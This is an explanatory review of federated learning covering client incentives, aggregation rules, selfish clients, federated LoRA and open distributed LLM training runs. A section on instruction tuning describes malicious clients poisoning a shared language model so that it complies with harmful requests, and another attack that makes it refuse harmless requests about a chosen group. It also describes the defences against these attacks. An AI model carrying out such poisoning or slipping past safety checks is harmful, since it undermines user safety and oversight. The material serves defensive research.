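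| How the server combined the updates | Reddit users | CIFAR-10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 9.2% | 1% |
| Mean with differential privacy | 21.2% | 11% |
| Median | 52.2% | 34% |

Each Reddit user had only about 15 to 50 test posts, so luck may explain some of the 9.2%. Luck is less likely to explain the rise to more than half under the median, which also lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points.

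The users who lost out under the plain mean typically wrote little, rather than having the most data, and used few different words, but their posts were unlike anyone else's. One user, for example, repeats "gucci gang" over and over. A model trained only on such posts predicts them easily.

The other users did not need these 7,377 users either. When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without them, its average accuracy went from 20.02% to 20.01%. A phone company can do without such users, but a group of ten hospitals might suffer much more from losing its largest member.

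### When joining pays

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out when a client should join. In the simplest version, each client estimates one number, such as the average effect of a treatment on its own patients. Client j has n_j samples, μ is the average variance of a single sample, and σ² is the variance of the true values across clients. Alone, the client has an expected squared error of μ/n_j. If it joins and uses the weighted mean of everyone's estimates, as in FedAvg, the error is

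μ/N + σ²·[(1 − p_j)² + Σ p_i²]

N is the total number of samples, p_j is client j's share of them, and the sum runs over the other clients. The first term is the variance, which falls as the group gains data. The second is the bias, which arises because the other clients' true values differ from client j's.

In one of their examples, μ is 10, σ² is 1, two small clients have 5 samples each and a large one has 25:

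| Who works together | Error of a small client in the group | Error of the large client |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 (alone) | 0.40 |
| The two small clients | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| One small client and the large one | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 0.41 |

When all three clients work together, the large client's variance falls from 0.400 to 0.286, but bias adds 0.122, so its total error rises slightly to 0.408. It would do better working with just one small client.

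Each small client also does better with only the other small client (1.50) than in the full group (1.55), because the large client holds 71% of the samples and pulls the mean towards its own value. The only stable arrangement is for the two small clients to work together without the large one. This is almost the reverse of a catfish effect, although "strong" here means only that a client has more data.

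If all clients have n samples each, joining lowers their expected error when n is below μ/σ², which is 10 in this example, and raises it when n is above. Three clients with 25 samples each would double their expected error by joining, from 0.40 to 0.80. The theory covers only averages and linear regression. It also compares expected errors, so joining could hurt a client with unusual patients more than the formula predicts.

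### How a newcomer affects the others

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects*, asked what one more client does to those already there. For a linear model trained by K clients, where client k has D_k examples, they give the error as

(dγ²/K²)·Σ 1/D_k + (1 − 1/K)·σ²

Here d is the number of input features, γ² is the noise in the data and σ² again measures the differences between clients. They prove that each newcomer can help or hurt, and that the effect can reverse as more clients of the same kind join. With dγ² = 10, the formula gives these errors:

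| Newcomers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID data (σ² = 0): one client with 25 examples, newcomers with 5 each | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Different data (σ² = 1): one client with 5 examples, newcomers with 25 each | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the first small client raises the error by half, and the group needs four small clients to clearly beat the large client alone. In the second row, the first few clients to join help a lot. By the tenth, little variance remains to remove, and the growing bias outweighs the remaining gain.

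The harm in the first row depends on how the server weights the clients. The formula's first term is the variance of an unweighted mean, but Li, Luo and colleagues define their training objective with weights proportional to dataset size. With those weights, the first newcomer would lower the error from 0.40 to 0.33, and each later one would lower it further.

### What happened at real hospitals

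In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a model called EXAM at 20 institutions. It uses a chest X-ray and medical records to predict how much oxygen a patient will need. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who needs a treatment than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On each site's own test patients, locally trained models averaged 0.795 and the shared model averaged 0.920. On test patients from all the sites, the local models averaged 0.667.

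The average gain is weak evidence about the strongest sites, because it counts every site equally and large gains at small sites could dominate it. According to the paper's supplement, the largest site had 2,994 cases and the smallest had 24, and the five largest held 70% of the total. Dayan and colleagues describe marked gains at sites with little data or very few severe cases. But the large sites seem to have benefited too. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports better accuracy on every site's test set, including those of sites with relatively large datasets.

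The largest hospitals did less well in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), which used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The table shows the change in AUC when a hospital switched from its own model to the shared one:

| Model | Average over 21 hospitals | Smallest hospital (86 patients) | Two largest hospitals |
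|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.002 | not given in the text | Slight but significant loss |
| Small neural network | +0.060 | +0.351 | Slight but significant loss |
| Random forest | +0.053 | +0.368 | No significant loss reported |

The smallest hospital's gains are very uncertain because it tested on only a fifth of its patients, about 17 people. The 95% confidence interval for its gain with the random forest runs from 0.09 to 0.63. For most hospitals, the interval included zero. With the neural network, AUC fell significantly, by 0.088, at one hospital, the Hospital Estadual de Luziânia. Wichmann and colleagues blame the difference between that hospital's data and everyone else's.

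A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and here the server pooled the hospitals' trees without averaging any parameters. Each hospital supplied trees in proportion to its number of patients, so the smallest supplied about 3 of the 550. This method helped most reliably, with an average gain at 16 of the 21 hospitals.

Large sites gained in EXAM but not in the Brazilian project. One likely reason is that EXAM had to learn from X-rays, which takes a lot of data, while the Brazilian models used only 22 routine measurements. In Donahue and Kleinberg's terms, a harder task has a larger μ, so a hospital needs more patients before it can do without the other hospitals.

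### Brain tumours and a site with bad labels

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, a brain tumour. They scored it by the overlap between its outline and an expert's. It scored 33% higher than a public model trained on 231 patients for the part of the tumour relevant to surgery, and 16% higher for the whole tumour.

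These gains don't show whether joining was worthwhile for a strong site, because they weren't measured against the site's own model. In the closest test, each of the four largest sites, all with more than 200 patients, trained the public model further on its own data. Pati and colleagues combined the four models into an ensemble, and the shared model was not significantly better than this ensemble. They conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but the test supports this only weakly. The ensemble was already a collaboration between four sites, and the test doesn't show how any one of them would have done alone.

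Adding more sites also brought diminishing returns. An intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites was much better than the public model. The final model was trained on more than twice as many patients but was not significantly better than the intermediate one.

Some sites had labelled their scans wrongly. The organisers found and corrected the errors that visibly lowered the shared model's score during training. They found the errors at Site 48 only after training, when they noticed the model's unusually low score there, and left them uncorrected. The shared model kept improving anyway, probably because Site 48 had only 46 patients, or 0.7% of the total. Pati and colleagues say they don't know how much better the model would have been without the bad labels.

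### Drug companies

The ten pharmaceutical companies in the MELLODDY project were all fairly strong clients. They trained on 2.6 billion measurements of how more than 21 million molecules behave in laboratory tests. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that each company's models improved overall, and improved markedly more at predicting a drug's safety and how the body processes it. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

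The gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, reports that the models closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score for classification and 2% for predicting numerical values. If a company's classifier scored 0.70 out of 1, closing 4% of the gap would raise it to 0.712. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions also grew by a median of 12%. Joining is worth the effort only if slightly better predictions save enough in the laboratory.

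Drug companies have continued to try the method. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes FAITE, a five-company pilot for drugs such as antibodies. It also describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. Lilly is presumably the strong client here, and it gains data it couldn't otherwise use.

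### Clients that take without giving

The server can easily spot a free-rider that returns the parameters it received unchanged. A free-rider can hide better by guessing what the other clients will send, and the latest change in the shared model is a reasonable guess that requires no training.

Other self-interested clients do train, but exaggerate their updates so that the shared model suits their own data. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning*, call them selfish clients. Such a client first estimates the others' average update, m, from the last change in the shared model. If its own honest update is u and there are k clients, it sends

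α·k·(u − m) + m

When the server takes the plain mean, the result is (1 − α)·m + α·u. The client can therefore choose its own influence, α, between 0 and 1. An honest client has α = 1/k, while a free-rider might send only the guess, which gives α = 0.

Suppose one of 50 clients is selfish. The other 49 move a parameter by 1 on average, while training on the selfish client's data would move it by 3. With α = 0.3, the selfish client sends 0.3 × 50 × (3 − 1) + 1 = 31, and the mean becomes (49 + 31)/50 = 1.6. If it had sent 3, the mean would have been 1.04.

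Augello and colleagues found that selfish behaviour by 2% of the clients, or one in 50, could reduce accuracy by up to 36%. In one experiment, 50 clients each held two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A single selfish client did better the more it exaggerated, while the honest clients did worse. When there were two selfish clients, exaggeration helped them only up to α = 0.3. Beyond that, each tried to cancel the other's updates, and both lost accuracy. With three or more and no defence, training failed to converge.

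Rejecting selfish clients would throw away useful data, so Augello and colleagues try to recover their honest updates. The server treats any update longer than the median length as suspect and replaces it with a mixture of that update and the coordinate-wise median. They report that this removes the harm without making the shared model worse. But nearly half of all updates are longer than the median even when every client is honest, so the server will also alter many honest updates.

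### Payment for contributions

Payment could keep a strong client in the group even if the shared model is of little use to it. Li, Luo and colleagues propose a market in which a client can help to train the model, buy the finished model or do without it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for the clients that train. A client that trains receives the value of the model, minus its costs, plus its reward. If the model is worth 5 to a strong client and training costs it 8, the client loses 3 by joining without a reward but gains 1 with a reward of 4.

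The reward can be negative, so a client that contributes little may have to pay to take part. When clients' data differ a lot, the best arrangement in this theory is to exclude clients with small datasets from training and sell them the model. These weak clients can still benefit from the strong ones without affecting the model.

The rewards in this scheme depend on dataset size, which a client can lie about. The server could instead measure how much each client improves the model. One way is to train with and without the client and compare the results, but this can leave clients with similar data unrewarded. Suppose hospitals A and B hold equivalent data that raise accuracy by 10 points, whether one or both take part, and hospital C's data add another 10. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the accuracy, so neither would receive a reward.

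The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this problem. It is the value a client adds when clients join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. A and B get 5 points each and C gets 10. But computing it exactly requires a result for every possible group of clients, and 20 hospitals can form about a million groups.

Clients can also game the Shapley value. If A registers twice under different names, three clients share the 10 points equally. A's two accounts get 6.7 points and B gets 3.3, although A has contributed nothing new. A client that obtains the test data can also train on it to raise its score.

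Identity checks make false registrations harder among hospitals than among phones. But Pati and colleagues had no general way to measure each site's contribution, and they call for one so that future projects can judge the quality of a site's data as well as its quantity.

### Taking only what helps

A personal model lets a client use the shared model only as far as it helps. Yu and colleagues tested simple versions that a client can make without anyone's cooperation. The client trains the finished shared model further on its own data, sometimes with a penalty for moving too far from the original parameters or predictions. With the most successful version for each Reddit user, only 0.04% of users did worse than with a model trained only on their own data, down from 9.2% with the unadapted shared model. With median aggregation, the share fell from 52.2% to 18.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect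 that the median had kept these remaining users from contributing to the shared model, which left them with a poor starting point.

*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes MELLODDY's network, which had a "trunk" that all the companies trained together and a "head" that each company kept for itself. This let the companies share what they had learned about molecules in general while each predicted the results of its own laboratory tests.

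Donahue and Kleinberg also analysed a client that mixes the two models, giving its own a weight of w and the shared one 1 − w. They prove that the best w is always below 1, so in expectation every client gains something by joining. In their theory, the best weight works out as

w = b / (b + μ/n_j − μ/N)

where b is the bias from the earlier formula. In the three-client example, b is 0.12 for the large client and 1.27 for a small one. The large client should give its own model a weight of 0.52, which lowers its error from 0.40 to 0.34. A small client should use 0.42, and its error falls to 1.01, well below the 1.33 it could reach by mixing with the other small client only. With mixing, then, the strong client gains by joining and the weak ones gain from having it there.

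This doesn't always happen. In another of their examples, three clients have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. With mixing, the small clients have a slightly lower error without the large one (0.278 against 0.280). The conflict disappears if each client can choose a separate weight for every other client's model, because it can set any weight to zero. The best weights then give the small clients an error of 0.269 in the full group. Fang and colleagues' one-way learning is a cruder way to choose among peers.

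### Mixing when some clients may be malicious

The same formula can show how much a client should rely on the others when some of them may be malicious. Suppose attackers shift the shared value by a distance Δ, independently of the honest clients' errors. The shift adds Δ² to b, so the best w rises:

| Shift caused by attackers | Large client's w | Its error | Small client's w | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
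| 0 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Training alone | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.00 |

With a shift of 1, a small client that used only the shared model would have an error of 2.55, so it would be better off alone. If it mixes the shared model with its own, its error is only 1.26. The large client has much less to gain and should rely almost entirely on its own model. Attackers can therefore remove a strong client's reason to join with a much smaller shift than they would need for a weak client.

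These weights are right only if the client knows roughly how large the shift can be. A plain mean puts no limit on the shift, so any w below 1 leaves the client exposed. Mixing therefore works best alongside robust aggregation. A client can also choose w by testing different mixtures on its own data, which would reveal a large shift but not a backdoor.

Personal models also give clients less reason to exaggerate their updates, since a client can fit a model to its own data without distorting other clients' models. Augello and colleagues point out that this doesn't satisfy a client that wants to change the shared model. A company might want that if its customers will use the shared model directly.

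## Do the same effects appear when the shared model is a language model?

Most of the experiments so far used small image classifiers. Language models have billions of parameters, so few clients can train a whole one, and sending all its parameters every round would take too long. Clients therefore usually fine-tune a model that is already trained, which means they train it a little further, and they change only a small part of it.

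### Low-rank adapters

The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Every client holds the same pretrained model and leaves its parameters frozen. Beside each large table of parameters W₀, the client adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, and trains only those:

output = W₀x + s·BAx

Here x is the input and s is a fixed scale. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million parameters. In an adapter of rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows. At r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many as W₀. A higher rank allows a more complex change to the model but takes more memory and communication.

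The simplest way to combine adapters is to average the clients' Bs and As separately, as FedAvg would. But *PreLort* (2026) points out that multiplying the averaged matrices does not give the average of the clients' products. Averaging two correct versions of the tiny network that multiplied its input by u and then by v gave a wrong one for the same reason.

### The bucket effect

Averaging the factors position by position also forces all clients to use the same rank. If one phone can manage only rank 8, a workstation that could handle rank 200 has to use rank 8 too. The phone's hardware limits the workstation even if the phone's update is good. Researchers call this the bucket effect, because a bucket holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as wasted resources at the better-equipped clients.

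Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources*, proposed a remedy called FlexLoRA. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It multiplies each client's B and A to get that client's full update.
2. It averages the full updates, weighted by the number of training examples.
3. It splits the average into components, from strongest to weakest, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
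4. It sends each client as many of the strongest components as the client's rank allows.

If the components have strengths 5, 3 and 1, a rank-3 client receives the whole average. A rank-1 client receives only the first component, which gives a relative error of √(3² + 1²) / √(5² + 3² + 1²), or 0.53. Real updates can be easier to compress. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, the first 30 components reproduced the average with an error of 0.16.

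Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters across more than 1,600 clients, each with its own language task and a rank between 8 and 200. They tested the model on clients not used in training and measured Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. FedAvg with the same small rank for every client scored 56.53 ± 0.17, while FlexLoRA scored between 57.39 and 58.07, depending on the mix of ranks. When clients trained with Adam, a better optimiser, the single-rank score rose to 61.29 ± 0.93, and FlexLoRA's scores of 61.34 to 62.20 were within that margin.

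Mixed ranks also sped up training. In a smaller test with 200 clients, an even mix of ranks reached a target loss in 15 rounds, compared with 48 when every client used the same small rank. Bai and colleagues calculate that this reduced resource use by about two thirds, but they include the frozen model, which clients run but don't send. By their parameter counts, the average adapter in the even mix is about 48 times as large as the small one, so the clients would send about 15 times as much data in total.

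These experiments compare a group of weak clients with a mixed group, as a test of the catfish effect should, but the scores are for the shared model, and Bai and colleagues don't report separate results for clients with small and large adapters. Their results show that strong clients can contribute more when weak ones no longer limit them. It is less clear whether the weak clients also end up with better models, since they receive only the strongest components.

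According to *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), HetLoRA handles mixed ranks by padding small adapters with zeros and averaging the factors, so the product of the averaged factors still differs from the average of the clients' products. FLoRA stacks the clients' factors, which preserves the products exactly, but ten rank-8 clients then produce a rank-80 adapter that every client must download. FedPA-LoRA lets clients keep their own factors and draws each client's product towards a shared reference.

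FlexLoRA keeps the download small but requires more computation on the server. Bai and colleagues say that the computation for the decomposition doesn't depend on the number of clients, while *SeFoRA* (2026) puts the server's computation at d·N²·r² for N clients, rank r and tables of width d. Both could be right for different ways of computing the decomposition. A full decomposition takes on the order of d³ operations for any number of clients, and a method that exploits the low rank takes fewer as long as N·r is below d. *SeFoRA* also objects that FlexLoRA has no proof of convergence.

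Two papers from November 2026 address other sources of error. In *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, clients train only B and keep A at random values that change periodically, which removes the mismatch and halves the clients' overhead. Each client also adapts its learning rate to its rank. Weighting by sample count made sense for small clients with IID data, but *Align Before Aggregation* warns that it gives a client with many examples a large weight even if its update is poorly aligned with the shared components. Its method aligns the updates before averaging them.

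### Large and small language models as teachers

The clients in these methods share one frozen model. In *FedMKT* (2024), the clients have different models, and the server has a larger one. The server's model, LLaMa2-7B, has 7 billion parameters, while the four clients' models, from the GPT-2, OPT, Bloom and LLaMa families, have about 1.1 to 1.5 billion each. The large and small models learn from each other.

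On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, each small model scored 5% to 7% higher, in relative terms, than when its client trained it alone. The large model scored 30% higher than it did without any fine-tuning and reached about 96% of its score after centralised fine-tuning.

The gains over training alone show that the small models benefit from joining, but they don't isolate the large model's contribution. Each small model could also have learned from the other three, which were trained on other data. The experiment lacks a control in which the same four small models exchange knowledge without LLaMa2-7B. Comparing the large model with its version before fine-tuning is also a weak test, because almost any relevant training should help. FedMKT is therefore evidence that mutual teaching works between language models of different sizes, but not that a strong model teaches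 better than weak ones do.

### Malicious clients in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests, and usually also to refuse harmful ones. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested what happens when some clients train the model to comply with harmful requests. Three of their ten clients were malicious. The shared model was Llama2-7B with a rank-32 adapter, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a separate classifier judged safe, for two sets of malicious training data:

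| Server's method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 |
| Mean | 25.96 | 11.35 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 |
| Mean, then safety training with existing data | 44.23 | 34.32 |
| Mean, then safety training with the model's own data | 72.88 | 72.69 |
| Mean, then safety training with another model's data | 84.23 | 83.08 |

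The attacks hardly changed helpfulness on ordinary requests, which was 4.19 out of 10 without an attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with one. A server that tests only helpfulness would therefore miss the attack.

Ye and colleagues argue that robust rules fail because honest and malicious updates look alike. Both kinds of client train the model to give detailed answers, but honest clients use ordinary requests and malicious clients use harmful ones. In a test with four malicious clients out of ten, the updates did not form clear groups by similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

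The set-up also put the robust rules at a disadvantage. Krum needs at least five updates per round to guarantee protection against even one attacker, and it had only three. In about 18% of rounds, two or three of the clients would have been malicious, making them the majority. But Krum did little better in groups of 50 and 100 clients with the same malicious share, where it scored 10.77 and 14.04, compared with 11.35 and 9.42 for the mean.

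Safety training by the server worked much better. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the shared adapter on 1,000 examples of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe answers. Examples from existing data repaired only part of the damage. When a language model generated the examples, the repaired model was safer than the one trained without attackers, so the improvement reflects extra safety training as well as repair. The server doesn't need to identify the malicious clients to use this defence, but it has to know which behaviour to correct.

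*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that this defence might miss, in which malicious clients make the shared model refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, such as lawyers or gamers. A server that trained the model to refuse harmful requests would have no particular reason to test harmless ones about that group. The refusal rate rises with the share of malicious clients. When 20% of clients are malicious, general helpfulness and safety also tend to fall, because the malicious clients replace honest ones that would have contributed safety data.

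Later work has returned to detecting malicious clients. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), the server uses a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of malicious training in the adapter updates. This could work even though Ye and colleagues saw no clear groups, because a classifier can learn patterns that overall similarity doesn't show. However, it may not recognise a new kind of attack.

Ye and colleagues tested only one base model, and their results also depended heavily on the honest clients' data. When the honest clients used a different collection of conversations, the model gave safe responses only 43.27% of the time with no attacker present, 23 points lower than with the first collection. Well-meaning clients can therefore also weaken a model's safety if their data contain few good refusals.

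### Training runs open to outsiders

Some projects use similar methods to pool computing power instead of private data. Contributors train one language model from scratch over the internet, on public text that the organisers assign. A strong contributor is mainly one with fast, well-connected machines. The organisers can test an update on the text that its contributor was supposed to use, which a federated server can't do with private data.

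Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion, accepted only approved participants. Their own team, known for the Templar project, let anyone join. They first trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes as the first truly open run of its kind. In March 2026 they followed it with Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Participants still needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

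The team checks contributions with a system called Gauntlet. A validator measures the shared model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update, both on a small batch of the contributor's assigned text and on a small batch of other text. If an update lowers the loss by 0.010 on the assigned text but by 0.012 on the other text, the contributor may have copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. The validator tests only some contributors this way in each round, so it also keeps a running ranking. Accepted updates are then rescaled according to their median length, so a single huge update can't dominate the average.

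In each round, a mean of 24.4 contributors submitted updates, and 16.9 of these were included in the average. Some of the rejected updates had failed the checks, while others may have exceeded the limit of 20 accepted per round. The loss test is suited to catching weak, lazy or faulty contributors, whose updates help too little. It offers less protection against a backdoor, which need not raise the loss on ordinary text.

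Pluralis Research relies more on checking machines and software. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis's 40-day run in May and June 2026, which trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. An admission service checks each machine's memory and connection and verifies that its software is unmodified. The software check matters because the system weights each machine's parameters by the number of examples it processed, and someone running modified software could overstate that number, as a client can with FedAvg's sample counts.

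The bucket effect appears here too. If every machine has to finish a step before the next one starts, the slowest sets the pace for all. Agora avoids this by dividing the model into seven stages and sending more work to the faster machines in each stage. The machines in a stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, without stopping work. Three rules limit the damage from outdated or unreliable machines:

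- A newcomer with outdated parameters receives the averages for 400 steps but has no weight in them.
- It then trains for 100 more steps, still with no weight.
- A machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds has to leave.

In tests with a smaller model, training tolerated differences of up to ten to one between machines. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging. During the main run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. The team's comparison run in a data centre had a slightly lower loss.

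The run was more controlled than the word "open" suggests. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, along with four machines in each of the other five stages, and only its machines computed the averages. It admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. Of 3.3 million requests to join, 99.98% failed, mostly because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% of the refusals were for reasons such as modified software or an unreachable machine, so the run provides little evidence of how well the software check stops a determined attacker.

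### Payment and outside evidence

Covenant-72B's contributors earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. An earlier Bittensor project gave the whole reward to the best model, which encouraged contributors to hoard their models, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). Its replacement pays in proportion to work done. Pluralis gives contributors a public score and ranking. It also divides the model so that nobody holds all of it, which it hopes will keep the model's value with the people who trained it.

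Payment also makes contributors depend on whoever controls the money. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to the company's projects (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Bittensor's currency fell 15% within two hours. Steeves replied that he cannot suspend payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

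The figures on rejected updates, failures and recovery all come from the projects themselves. The finished Covenant-72B model is easier to check because anyone can download it. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and a Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%.

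LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, however. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that Covenant-72B would have been a pleasing model in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned for 2026. This is an outside opinion of the model, not a test of how the training run would cope with malicious contributors.
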